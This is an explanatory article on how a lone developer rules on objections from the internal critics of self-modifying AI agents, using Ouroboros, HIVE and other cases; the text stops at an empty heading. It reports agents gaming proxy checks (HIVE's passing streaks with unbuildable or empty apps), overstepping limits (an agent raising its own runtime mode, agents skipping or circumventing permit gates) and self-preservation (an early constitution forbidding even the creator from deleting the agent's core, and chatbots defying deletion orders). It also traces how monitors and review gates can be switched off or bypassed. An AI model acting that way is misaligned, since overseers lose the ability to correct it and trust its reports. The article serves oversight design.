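# When one developer has the last word on their own AI system's objections

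## Internal objections and who rules on them

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights, so that later tasks run on the changed version. Many such agents contain an internal critic, such as a second model or a set of tests, that examines proposed changes and can object to them. When one person builds and runs the agent alone, that person usually wants the change, wrote the critic and decides whether its objections stand. This arrangement is quick and cheap, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the developer's claim that the system's own checks were mistaken.

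### What a self-modifying agent changes

A present-day agent is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the ordinary software around the model the scaffold. They write the agent at time *t* as *A* = (*θ*, *Σ*), where *θ* is the weights and *Σ* is the scaffold, and they divide the scaffold into four parts. Prompts are standing instructions in words. Memory holds notes that the agent looks up in later tasks. Tools are programs it can call, such as a web search or a command line. Control logic determines which step comes next and includes any safety limits.

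Changing the weights requires more training, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does. Scaffold edits are faster and easier to undo, so a lone developer will mostly deal with those.

The temporary state an agent builds up during a task, such as a half-finished plan, doesn't count as self-modification, and the agent usually discards it at the end. Ren and colleagues reserve the term self-improvement for changes that last. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction, based on which of its own parts an agent can alter from experience rather than which parts it has. An assistant that notes a file name halfway through a job has not modified itself, but one that adds "skip the slow tests" to its standing instructions has, because the edit affects every later job.

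This kind of editing can make an agent steadily worse if nothing checks it. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written instruction files with no task, test run or judgement to guide them. Every model performed worse with the rewritten files on every benchmark, and after thirty rounds the average loss on one of them, SkillsBench, was 15 points. The first knowledge lost was what the models would not have produced unprompted, which was largely what made the files useful. Self-modification with checks has a better but still modest record. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but lists independent validation among the main constraints on further progress.

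### One change, from proposal to decision

One unusually well-documented case is the Infinity Machine, a research agent that one independent researcher built for a single operator with a laptop and a cloud account. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) divides the system into two parts. The "genome" holds everything the agent may change about itself, including its prompts, tools and a playbook of lessons. The "kernel" holds the scoring programs, the budget and the acceptance rules, and the agent cannot write to it.

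In October 2026, after sixteen runs on three problems, the system reviewed its notes and wrote four lessons into the playbook, including to avoid repeating searches already tried in earlier notes and to give certain restricted searches a sixty-second trial before committing money to them. The edited playbook then went to the kernel's gate, which serves as the internal critic. The gate checks that an edit touches only permitted files, and no more than twelve of them. It also runs the old and new versions on two sets of tasks, one of them held back, and accepts the new version only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the old one.

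Grading took 57 minutes and cost $8.22. The new version scored 0.944 on the first set of tasks, against 0.927 for the old one, and both scored 1.000 on the held-back set. The new version also cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the gate rejected it. Had it passed, later runs would have loaded the new playbook, with the old one stored as a backup. Had the gain been larger than 0.3, the kernel would have held the change for human review, on the assumption that a jump of that size is more likely to be an anomaly than a real improvement.

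Santhanalakshmi Ganesan notes that with a single trial the gain is within noise, and calls the trade of double the cost for 0.017 points "a policy question for a human". The only human involved is the operator, who also built the gate and set its limit. Meanwhile, the operator had three times written new search strategies into the system by hand. The gate never examined those edits because they went into the kernel. The first mathematics session after one of them produced one of the project's best results. The paper discloses all of this.

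### What counts as a critic, and what counts as an objection

The Infinity Machine's gate is a set of automatic tests with fixed thresholds. Other critics are language models. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which a coding agent submits its work, a reviewing agent approves it or asks for changes, and the coder tries again until it gets approval. Nothing in this loop can overrule the reviewer. The paper's experiments compare a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders that review one another, and a single project-manager agent that reviews all the coders.

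A developer can also ask several models to review the same change and require a minimum number of usable reviews, or give the reviewing model a document of written principles to check the change against. These forms are easy to combine. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs automatic checks first and then has a panel of models review the change against a written constitution.

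From here on, an objection is a recorded statement by the internal critic that a change or action should not go ahead, with its reason. A statement can be an objection whether or not the critic has feelings. "Rejected: cost 2.02 times the old version, limit 1.5" is an objection, and so are three paragraphs of worried prose from a language model. If the prose includes a phrase like "I am not comfortable with this", whoever rules on the objection should treat the phrase as an output like any other and decide whether the stated reason is a good one.

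A ruling is the decision to uphold or overrule an objection. The sole arbiter is the one person whose ruling nobody else can reverse.

A developer can work alone without having the last word. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco who used four AI agents to deliver in nine weeks a project planned for four people over eighteen weeks. The engineer directed the agents and reviewed the core code alone. But a human reviewer still had to approve each release after the automatic checks, and an accessibility specialist signed off on every feature, so the bank could refuse the work. A developer at home with a cloud account has no institution that can do this unless they arrange for one.

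### Four roles, often one person

Every ruling involves four roles. They are easy to confuse in a one-person project because nothing forces the developer to separate them. The Infinity Machine shows how they can work in practice.

| Role | What the role involves | Who held it in the Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Originates the change, or sets the agent to work on it | The agent for the playbook; the operator for the hand-written strategies |
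| Owner of the critic | Chooses its models, tests, principles and thresholds, and can alter them | The operator |
| Judge of the objection | Upholds or overrules it | The kernel, by fixed rule; the operator for any change the kernel parks |
| Beneficiary | Gains if the change goes live | The operator, whose results and paper depend on the system |

The proposer's role is the hardest to assign. Even when a self-modifying agent drafts every word of a change, the developer is not a neutral party, because the developer chose the goal the change serves and will often be waiting for it.

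Solo developers held several roles at once long before agents could edit themselves. *SHAPR* (2026), a framework for people who write research software alone, lists problem framer, domain expert, architect, developer, tester and evaluator among the roles one researcher holds simultaneously. It warns that the reasons for a design decision can become hard to recover without explicit boundaries between these roles.

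AI systems now fill many of the roles, including those whose purpose is to say no. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, published his own setup for the coding agent Claude Code as a free package. *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), from the UN University Campus Computing Centre, described it in the spring as having fifteen AI roles. Tan's later description in *gstack* (2026) lists twenty-three "specialists", among them a code reviewer, a head of quality assurance and a chief security officer that audits the code against standard lists of vulnerabilities and threats. One command gets a second opinion from a competing company's model, which can serve as a pass-or-fail gate. Another warns the user before destructive operations such as deleting a database table, but the user can "override any warning."

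Paperclip is an open-source project that developed around the agent OpenClaw. According to the UN University Campus Computing Centre, its user hires a chief-executive agent, which then hires a coder, a quality reviewer and any other agents the company needs, each running on a model that suits its job. The user checks in as the board and holds a "board-level override". An objection from the quality reviewer can therefore pass through the whole organisation before it reaches the user, who is the only human in it.

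Having many roles also doesn't guarantee many independent opinions. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation with one kind of human worker and eight AI roles, including a security auditor, notes that one AI system can fill several roles. The security auditor and the programmer may be the same model with different instructions.

### Conflict of interest

A person ruling on an objection has a conflict of interest if they gain from one of the possible answers, whether or not they act on that interest. The gain can be money, but it can also be a demonstration that works by Friday, a publishable result, or not having to throw away a week's work. Because the conflict lies in the situation, an outsider can establish that it exists without knowing what the developer was thinking.

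A conflict of interest is different from dishonesty and from lack of skill. A dishonest developer believes the objection is sound but records that it is not. An unskilled developer cannot tell whether the objection is sound, and would do no better with nothing at stake. An honest expert can still have a severe conflict of interest, which is why the old maxim against judging one's own cause makes no exception for honest people. These problems need different remedies, because training will not remove a stake in the outcome, and a disinterested reviewer is little help if they cannot read the code.

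A conflict of interest does not guarantee a bad ruling. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's paper about a self-improving agent would presumably have read better with a successful self-improvement, but Ganesan let the gate's rejection stand and wrote that there was no evidence yet that the system improves itself on the problems it had worked on.

### An invented month

The following example is invented, and its figures come from no real project. A developer works alone on a self-modifying agent. In one month the agent proposes 200 changes to itself. The internal critic objects to 50 of them. The developer, who is the sole arbiter, upholds 10 objections and overrules 40. (The volume is realistic, and somewhat below that of the agent run by Razzhigaev and colleagues, which made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself in 161 days.)

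If the developer publishes only those four numbers, an outsider learns that the critic raises objections and that the developer can overrule them, and does so four times in five. A developer with excellent judgement could overrule that often, even though the rate sounds bad.

An objection is sound if the change it opposed would have done more harm than good. Let *a* be the number of sound objections among the 10 that the developer upheld, and *b* the number among the 40 that the developer overruled. The developer then made (10 − *a*) + *b* wrong rulings, and the critic raised 50 − *a* − *b* unsound objections. The published figures fix the 10, the 40 and the 50, but not *a* or *b*, so *a* could be anything from 0 to 10 and *b* anything from 0 to 40.

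| What really happened | *a* | *b* | Wrong rulings by the developer | Unsound objections by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was always right | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The critic was always right | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Both were right half the time | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

All three rows produce the same monthly report, and research on real systems gives no reason to rule out either of the first two in advance. Critics can be close to useless. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested seven methods by which agents improve their own prompts, skills and memories, on six models and with more than ten million model calls. Some candidate changes were helpful, but choosing among them by their noisy evaluation scores was no better than chance at separating helpful changes from harmful ones. A developer whose critic relied on such scores could reasonably overrule 40 objections.

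But the developer can just as easily be wrong, and the mistake can seem sensible at the time. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) examined 383 changes that a critic had rejected after replaying earlier cases. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the fault that had prompted them but damaged other behaviour that the system was supposed to protect. Anyone who checked only the original fault would have approved all 211, and a developer focused on one bug is badly placed to notice what the fix broke elsewhere. The critic checked at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed further damage.

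The report also leaves out the 150 changes that drew no objection, some of which may have been the worst of the month. It counts all objections equally, although 39 of the 40 that were overruled might concern variable names and the other might concern the removal of a spending limit.

Acceptance rates have a similar weakness. The bank engineer in the study by Vilas Boas and colleagues accepted 90% of the AI-written code at first review without structural changes. Alone, that rate only describes the engineer's decisions. The defect record is evidence about the code, with one fault found after validation and none after release.

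Finally, the critic's owner can change the reported numbers without changing any decisions. Suppose the developer in the invented example makes the critic less strict, so that it raises only the 10 objections the developer would have upheld anyway. If the next month's proposals are identical, the report will show 200 changes, 10 objections and none overruled. The share of objections overruled will have fallen from 80% to zero, even though the same changes went live.

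## Tracing where the owner can set an objection aside

As the invented month showed, a developer can make objections disappear without overruling any of them. Before relying on such a system's numbers, anyone judging it therefore has to look for every point where one person can get a change past the critic, including points that nobody has labelled as an override. The owner is whoever holds the credentials that control the system, which in a one-person project means the developer.

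### Six questions for each kind of objection

Most agents produce several kinds of objection, such as a failed test and a model's written complaint, and each kind may take its own route through the system. For each kind, the person tracing the system should answer six questions:

1. Who raises it? Name the test, rule or model, and the person who chose it.
2. Who stores it? Find the file or database, and check that it keeps the reason as well as the verdict.
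3. Who can edit or delete the record? Anyone with full access to the machine can, unless a copy exists elsewhere.
4. Who can switch off the check? Include anyone who can loosen a threshold, swap the model or reduce what the critic gets to read.
5. Who rules on it? The answer may be a person, a fixed rule or the agent. It may also be nobody, if objections lapse by themselves.
6. Who learns of it? Find out whether anyone except the owner hears about the objection and the ruling.

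The settings around a rule determine how much force it has, so reading the rule alone isn't enough. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three such settings in Sentinel, a system for writing company policies as code. An "advisory" policy may fail with only a warning, a "soft mandatory" policy must pass unless someone overrides it, and a third level allows no override. The level is separate from the policy's logic, so an owner can turn a mandatory rule into a warning without editing the rule itself.

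Other systems have several ways past a single objection. Zwischen is an AI reviewer that can block a coding agent from using most of its tools. According to Zwischen's *Blocks and disputes*, the blocked agent can dispute the block by message, but the reviewer still decides. The user can overrule the reviewer on a specific issue by telling it to stand down. The user can also disable monitoring, which clears every open block, including any the user has never read.

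An objection can also expire. The reviewing tool in SkillsMP's *reviewer-blocking-enable* blocks a coding agent up to three times by default, then lets it through. The tool's log could show three objections and no overrulings for a change that still went ahead.

In practice, any power given to the owner is also available to anyone who can pass as the owner. Bau Lab (2026) reported a case in which an agent accepted a false owner identity and gave up control of its system.

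### Ouroboros, from one developer to a small team

Ouroboros, the agent whose changes go to a panel of models for review, is a good system to practise on because its developers have published so much about it. It first ran on 16 February 2026 in a rented online notebook, controlled through a Telegram chat. The README for that version, since replaced, names Anton Razzhigaev as the only creator. The first person to message a new copy became its owner, and the agent ignored everyone else. By April a desktop version credited two creators, and the August paper has six authors. More people now work on the project, but the owner alone still controls the most important settings.

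The system has two layers. The first is a launcher and a supervisor, which start and stop the processes. The second is the agent itself, including its prompts, tools and review logic, stored in a repository (a folder of files with a recorded history) that the agent can rewrite. The longest-running documented copy is called Hope. It has talked with about 3,600 people, who can suggest changes and point out faults, but Razzhigaev and colleagues let Hope decide which suggestions to pursue.

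### The commit path

A commit is a set of edits saved to the repository's history, and each commit Ouroboros makes to its own repository is a self-modification. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the path in the August paper. The details of individual checks below come from the April release notes and may have changed since.

The path begins with preflight checks, which run as ordinary code with no model involved. In the releases that Razzhigaev and colleagues documented in April, these checks confirmed that version numbers agreed and that the change log had a new entry. They also blocked edits to core Python files unless the tests were edited too. These checks mostly catch omissions, since even a worthless new test would satisfy the last rule.

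The system then computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the staged change (the exact edits waiting to go in). Any further edit changes the fingerprint and cancels the reviews collected so far.

The review panel comes next and has three seats in the released version. The models in those seats compare the change with the agent's constitution, a document of numbered principles. If too few of them return a usable review, the panel lacks a quorum and cannot record a clean pass. Depending on a setting, another model also checks the whole repository for faults the change might cause elsewhere. Such faults were common in the study of rejected self-modifications described earlier.

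A serious finding from the panel or the whole-repository reviewer blocks the commit. The agent can revise the change and submit it again, and the system carries unresolved findings over to the next attempt.

If the reviewers approve the change, the system takes the fingerprint again and aborts if it differs from the earlier one. This prevents the agent from getting approval for one version and committing another. If the fingerprints match, the commit completes and the new version goes live.

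If something goes wrong later, a rollback restores an earlier reviewed state. Rollback follows a separate path that the constitution exempts from review. This makes sense in an emergency, when the fault may be in the review system itself, but it also gives the owner a way around the critic. Suppose the agent adds a new safety check on Monday and the owner restores Sunday's version on Tuesday. That removes the check without review. The panel approved Sunday's version before anyone had found a need for the check. Restoring the code may also fail to restore the agent's behaviour, for example if its memory has since changed.

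Objections can disappear on this path without any decision by the owner. The release notes from Razzhigaev and colleagues show that the system filed findings by checklist item until a fix on 8 April 2026. Two different findings under one item could merge into a single entry, and a later pass on that item could clear a finding that nobody had resolved. Another fix that day removed a limit of three critical findings on the status display. A count of overruled objections would have missed both faults, so the question about storage deserves a careful answer.

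### The switches the owner holds

Razzhigaev and colleagues describe no command for waiving an individual block by the panel. The owner can still get a blocked change through by altering the conditions under which the panel works.

The most visible switch is the runtime mode. In light mode the agent cannot edit its own repository. In advanced mode it can make ordinary edits, but not to protected files such as the constitution and the safety code. In pro mode it can edit those too, subject to review by a panel of models. In the April releases from Razzhigaev and colleagues, the owner picks the mode during setup and can later change it only by confirming in a desktop window. The developers tightened these rules after the agent found a way to raise its own mode.

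The whole-repository reviewer runs in the "max" context mode but not in "low". An owner might choose "low" just to save money, without meaning to avoid an objection, and would still lose the reviewer most likely to notice damage far from the edited lines.

That review could also be skipped without anyone using the switch. In a release of 6 April, Razzhigaev and colleagues made the system skip it, with a warning, whenever the material exceeded 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A separate task, Hope's deep review of its own code, kept failing because the files no longer fitted within a similar limit. Hope fixed this by writing a new method for choosing which files the reviewing model reads. The change passed review and was probably an improvement, but it also meant that the agent proposing changes had redesigned what one of its reviewers would see.

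Through model routing, the owner chooses which model does each job, including which models are on the panel, and could replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one. The panel can also end up with only one model by accident. When only one model provider is configured, the April version from Razzhigaev and colleagues fills the three seats with the owner's main and light models. If the owner has set both to the same model, that model fills all three seats. This still counts as a panel, although three copies of one model are likely to share blind spots.

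The August paper does add a useful safeguard. It treats routing as an audited change, and the evidence kept for each reviewed commit includes the routing and the context mode. An outsider with that evidence could see which models approved a change and whether the whole-repository review took place.

During setup the owner picks a review mode, and a tracer should check whether any mode turns a block into a warning. The April release notes also mention an audit log of bypasses, which the tracer should ask to see.

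A separate safety check uses a model to screen individual actions, such as running a command, unless fixed rules have already cleared them. If the system cannot reach a suitable model, it shows a warning and lets the action proceed unless a fixed prohibition blocks it. A mistake in the settings can therefore disable the model screening.

The spending cap and the emergency stop are different because they can halt work but cannot push a change through. The cap is outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools. If the money runs out halfway through a review, the panel has no quorum and the change does not pass. The emergency stop is a command, `/panic`, which kills every process. The supervisor reads it before the agent does.

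The owner of a desktop copy controls the computer it runs on, including the settings, the stored objections and the repository's history. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the agent wrote 94.2% of Hope's commits. Someone tracing Hope would want to know who wrote the rest and whether the panel reviewed those commits.

### What Hope's figures count

Razzhigaev and colleagues report that in the 161 days up to 6 August 2026, Hope made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself and 1,085 self-modification commits. They also report a "recent review block rate" of 63.5%.

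The 63.5% block rate doesn't fit with the counts of 1,522 attempts and 1,085 commits. Dividing 1,085 by 1,522 gives 71%, which would mean that reviewers blocked at most 29% of attempts. At a 63.5% block rate, only about 556 attempts would have passed, roughly half the number of commits.

One reason is that the block rate is "recent", and the paper gives no start date for it. If, for illustration, it covers the last 500 attempts and each successful attempt produced one commit, reviewers would have blocked about 318 of those 500 but only about 119 of the 1,022 before them, or 12%. The block rate would then have risen fivefold, and the important question would be why it rose.

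The figures may also measure different things. The paper's public counters come from the deployment's own feed, while its review totals come from a separate, redacted export. One change can take several attempts, and some commits may not have gone through review, because rollbacks are exempt.

"Blocked" is also a broad category that covers more than objections to the change itself. According to the release notes from Razzhigaev and colleagues, the recorded reasons for a block in the released version include a missing quorum, a reply that the system could not parse and an infrastructure failure. Hope runs on a separate line of development, so its block rate may or may not include these cases.

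Even a block rate with a clear definition and period would not show whether the blocks were right. The share of objections overruled in the invented month had the same limit. The problems described in the release notes vary widely in seriousness. In April, all three panel members blocked a redesign of the mobile layout because the version number had not gone up, even though the whole-repository reviewer had passed every item. The next day's notes describe a series of extra reviews by several models before a major release. The first review produced 21 findings, including a critical flaw that could have let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Razzhigaev and colleagues fixed the problems in both cases. To learn how often the critic is right, someone would have to judge each change in a sample of blocked changes on its merits.

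### When nobody may overrule the agent

The original Ouroboros had a version of the opposite fault, an objection that no human can set aside. Its early constitution made the agent's identity core untouchable and called it the agent's "soul". The core included the constitution itself. A revision in the first weeks closed what the change log calls loopholes, and one of the new rules was that no command, not even the creator's, could delete the core. Razzhigaev and colleagues list twelve adversarial test scenarios that came with the revision, though a later release reclassified them as documentation.

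In practice, the owner could still use the emergency stop in the same version and held the accounts that stored the agent's files. The clause only governed what the agent would do if the owner asked it to delete the core. But the clause could matter a great deal if the core became the problem, for example after a bad edit or an outsider's manipulation. The owner would then be trying to repair an agent that could rewrite its own code and whose highest principle was to resist that repair.

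The constitution in the August paper from Razzhigaev and colleagues resolves the conflict in the operator's favour. The agent may not use its agency to get around reviewed change control, and "operator shutdown, rollback, and replacement remain authoritative." No code, prompt or constitutional argument may delay the emergency stop. The agent still cannot delete or demote the first five principles, but those principles now also protect the operator's authority.

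### Stopping an agent and overruling its critic

Stopping an agent and overruling its critic both let a person prevail over the system, but mistakes in each have different consequences. A mistaken stop usually wastes time and money, and the owner can restart the agent the next day. Wrongly overruling the critic puts a harmful change into a system that will use it in every later task, possibly including later edits to itself. An emergency also leaves no time for a meeting, while a disputed change can usually wait.

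Any one authorised person should be able to stop the agent, but dismissing a serious objection may need more than one. Suppose two people would each wrongly approve one harmful change in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If either can overrule the critic alone, 19% of harmful changes can get through. If both have to agree, only 1% can. Now suppose each person is out of reach 10% of the time. If either can stop the agent, nobody is available to stop it 1% of the time, but if both have to agree, that rises to 19%. Real people's mistakes are rarely independent, so a second approval will help less than in this example, but the conclusion still holds.

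Stopping should not depend on the agent's cooperation either. In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) reported on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded case of Hope resisting a shutdown, which is reassuring but comes from a single deployment. Their design doesn't rely on Hope's cooperation, since the supervisor handles the stop command before Hope sees it.

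Stopping an agent can itself do harm, for instance by interrupting a payment or a data transfer. This is a reason to build the agent so that it can stop safely, but a weak reason to make it harder to stop.

The later constitution mentions shutdown, rollback and replacement together, but only shutdown just stops the agent. A rollback or replacement starts a different version or system, which may have a weaker critic or none. An owner who shuts the agent down and restarts it without a troublesome check has overruled that check, and the restart should be recorded as a ruling.

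### The finished table for Ouroboros

The table applies the six questions to the released desktop version. "Owner alone" marks each point where no other person has to agree. The owner alone also controls the emergency stop, but the table leaves it out because the stop cannot let a change through.

| Objection | Who raises it | Where the record is | Who can alter the record | Who can switch off or weaken the check | Who rules | Who learns of it |
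|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflight failure | Fixed code | Owner's computer | Owner alone | Owner alone, by editing the code; the agent through a reviewed commit | Fixed rule | Agent and owner |
| Block by the review panel | Models the owner chose | Owner's computer | Owner alone | Owner alone, by changing the models | The panel, on each new attempt | Agent and owner |
| Block by the whole-repository reviewer | A model the owner chose | Owner's computer | Owner alone | Owner alone, by choosing low context mode | The reviewer, on each new attempt | Agent and owner |
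| Refusal to edit a protected file | Fixed code | Owner's computer | Owner alone | Owner alone, by choosing pro mode; the panel still reviews the edit | Fixed rule | Agent and owner |
| Safety check on an action | A model the owner chose | Owner's computer | Owner alone | Owner alone, through the settings; it also lapses if no suitable model is reachable | The model | Agent and owner |
| Spending limit reached | Fixed code outside the agent | Owner's computer | Owner alone | Owner alone, by raising the limit | Fixed rule | Agent and owner |
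| Objection to a rollback | Nobody, because rollback is exempt from review | No record | Does not apply | Already off | Owner alone | Nobody |

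## Recognising how a lone developer's rulings go wrong

A table like the one for Ouroboros shows where the owner can set an objection aside, but not how well the owner uses that power. Rulings go wrong in at least six ways, most of which don't require bad faith. Experiments on self-serving judgement have found that a stake in the outcome can bias a person's judgement, but tiredness, a badly chosen test or absence can lead someone with nothing to gain to the same bad ruling. Each failure leaves a different mark in the records, so an outsider can often tell which one has happened.

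### Approving without reading

A developer tends to stop reading a question after answering the same kind a hundred times a day, when "yes" is nearly always right. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, which for a long time asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a later count of 97%.

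Like the bank engineer's acceptance rate, this figure doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they do disagree with it on some kinds of question.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

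The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files. Anthropic also published the result while promoting a replacement for the prompts, a model that reviews each action and blocked 89% of the same commands. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, though, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Permission prompts appear whether or not anything is wrong, so they aren't quite objections, but an internal critic that objects to almost everything will have much the same effect on the developer who has to answer it. The developer may have stopped weighing objections if rulings come seconds apart, take no longer for a large change than for a small one, and give no reason or always the same one. A log of when each objection and ruling was made is enough to check the timing.

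### Judging the paperwork instead of the result

Nobody can inspect everything an agent produces, so developers check a proxy, such as a test count or a completed form. The agent then works towards the proxy, which can keep improving while the product gets no better.

In *Recursive Verification-Surface Collapse in Self-Graded Autonomous Engineering Systems*, Kantamneni (2026) describes this happening three times in one project. His system, HIVE, ran on a single MacBook and was building an app for desktop computers and phones. One Claude model acted as director and assigned work to specialist agents, including a code reviewer, a "red team" that attacked the others' work and an evaluator that graded each cycle of work. By default, no human took part in a cycle. The system tracked and celebrated streaks of passing grades.

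At around cycle 42, HIVE had 1,688 passing tests, no failures and 32 perfect cycles in a row, but the software did not build. The tests exercised pieces of the program separately, and no cycle had required HIVE to build the whole program from a clean copy. *Recursive Verification-Surface Collapse in Self-Graded Autonomous Research Systems*, Kantamneni's longer paper on the same project, lists three more faults found in the same session: a malformed version number, a set-up process that worked only in a text terminal, and diagnostic output that the next program could not read. The paper also makes clear that a cycle could count as "perfect" even if the evaluator had passed it with warnings.

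HIVE responded with new checks. By cycle 72, the reviewers were confirming that agents had edited real source files and that the text of the code matched the specification. Seven cycles in a row passed review. A file search at the end of cycle 78 showed that HIVE had never produced an installable mobile app. When the next cycle ran the build tools, the iPhone version built but the Android version failed.

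So HIVE began requiring a successful build in every cycle. By cycle 96 it had built apps for both kinds of phone nine times in a row, but they were close to empty. Kantamneni noticed that the iPhone file had been identical, byte for byte, in cycles 80, 81 and 82, although all three builds had counted as successful.

In the second case, a person was reviewing changes himself. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) writes about Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during live shows. AI agents write most of its code. He built a gate that required a permit for every proposed change. The permit was a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence, such as passing tests.

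Agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times. Some fixes only added firmer wording to the agents' instructions. Others were optional scripts, which agents in a hurry were the least likely to install. Later fixes repaired earlier ones. One refreshed the evidence file before each upload and then blocked the upload because a file had changed, so nobody could upload anything. Claude wrote most of these fixes and Meiklejohn approved them. He admits that he treated new wording in a file as though it could stop an agent.

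After the gate started working, an agent added a heart animation to the live chat, with a correct permit and passing tests. The tests checked the page while it was still loading, but the page crashed once it had loaded. In April 2026, during a concert, every page of the app went blank. Undoing a change usually meant submitting another one, which would have had to pass the gate and the other automatic checks. Meiklejohn didn't have ten minutes to spare, so he bypassed his own gate and restored earlier versions directly at the hosting service. An emergency exemption would have allowed this, but it would also have created another way past the gate.

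This failure can be recognised from the reasons cited for approvals. If every reason concerns the process (tests passed, permit filed, streak intact) and nobody can say when a person last used the product, the records could equally describe HIVE at cycle 42. The quickest check is to install one approved change on a clean machine and try to use it.

### Who gains when a claim turns out to be false

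Kantamneni's theory is that HIVE's reviewers missed so much because no part of the system gained from exposing a false claim, and exposing one spoiled the project's record. The director both produced the work and dispatched the agents that judged it. The reviewers ran on the same model as the director, and nothing in their instructions or grades rewarded them for breaking a streak. Economists call the person who commissions work, and who suffers if it is bad, the principal. Kantamneni calls HIVE's arrangement a "null-set principal" because the set of parties who would gain from the truth is empty. He concludes that adding more internal reviewers makes matters worse, because they fail together and people find their number reassuring.

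Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because Kantamneni wanted a working app and so stood to gain from learning that he didn't have one. He concedes this in the longer paper, where he describes himself as a principal who was present for strategic instructions but absent from nearly all the cycle-by-cycle decisions, so the only party with a reason to check rarely did.

HIVE's reviewers did catch some real faults. In cycles 88 to 90, they rejected the same design document three times in a row, each time over a real fault in the code. Kantamneni had by then instructed HIVE that some actor must always benefit from exposing false claims, and the agents credited this instruction for the first rejection. He points out that an ordinary review might have caught the faults anyway, and that the agents' own explanation is the kind of evidence he argues readers should distrust.

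His two accounts also differ on who found the first broken build. In the shorter report, he checked it by hand. In the paper, a testing agent found it on its first serious run on a virtual machine. If the paper is right, one of HIVE's own agents exposed the false claim as soon as it could try the product. That would suggest the reviewers failed mainly because of what they examined, and less because of their incentives. One project without a comparison group can't settle the question.

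### Putting off a ruling

Delaying a ruling has consequences even when it feels neutral to the developer, because some version of the system keeps running in the meantime. If the disputed change is already live, not ruling on the objection has the same effect as overruling it. A lone developer has no colleague waiting for an answer, so nothing forces them to decide.

After the third failure began to show, at cycle 82, Kantamneni instructed HIVE to obtain at least one verdict per cycle from a system it could not edit. The agents proposed making each cycle's pass depend on checks run on the servers of GitHub, a code-hosting company. Adoption took 17 cycles, the longest delay of any decision in the project. Kantamneni again blames the missing principal, since no outside party suffered from the delay.

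The cycle table in the longer paper suggests a simpler explanation. For several cycles, it lists the proposals as awaiting ratification by the "PI", the principal investigator, who was Kantamneni, the sole arbiter. The delay was probably shorter than it sounds, because HIVE completed about ten of those cycles in roughly a day. Even so, all of them ran under a self-grading system that he had described in his own instruction as likely to be corrupted.

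A smaller deferral had done more visible damage. At cycle 73, HIVE's agents had marked two Android configuration files as a detail for "LATER". Nobody returned to them, and six cycles later the Android build failed because they were missing. HIVE then started a ledger of postponed items, in which an item becomes a medium warning after five cycles, a high one after ten, and a possible reason to end the streak after twenty.

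The sign of this failure is a growing number of objections that the developer has neither upheld nor overruled. A monthly report that counts only rulings will leave them out, so an outsider should ask how many objections are open, how old the oldest is, and whether the disputed changes are already running.

### Loosening the rule after an objection

A developer who keeps getting the same objection can change the rule that produces it. This even improves the published figures, as it did in the invented month.

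Many users of Claude Code do something like this with its permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Counting other methods, 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Some of these users may have been working on isolated machines where little could go wrong, and Anthropic doesn't report how many changed a setting in response to a particular prompt.

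An episode in HIVE is harder to classify. One of its agents had three cycles to find a measurable problem to work on, and by cycle 84 it had run out of time and had no suitable problem left. None of the existing verdicts fitted well, so the director created a new one, an "honest exit" for cases where a precondition had failed, and the evaluator's checks changed in the same cycle to recognise it. The cycle passed and the streaks continued. Kantamneni regards this as a good sign, because the alternative was to force the result under a misleading label. He may be right, but the system created a new category for its own case when it needed one, and nobody outside the system had to agree.

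In the "honest exit" case, the rule changed because there was no passing result. By contrast, when HIVE's reviewers rejected one design three times, their objections led the agents to rewrite the code and add a stricter test, which uses an error-detecting tool maintained by the developers of the Rust programming language. The design passed on the fourth attempt.

An outsider can look for this by comparing the date each threshold, exemption or reviewing model changed with the date that check last objected. A rule loosened shortly after an unwelcome objection deserves an explanation, and sometimes there will be a good one. Meiklejohn's gate at one point blocked every upload, and the only sensible response was to relax it.

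### Being talked out of a limit

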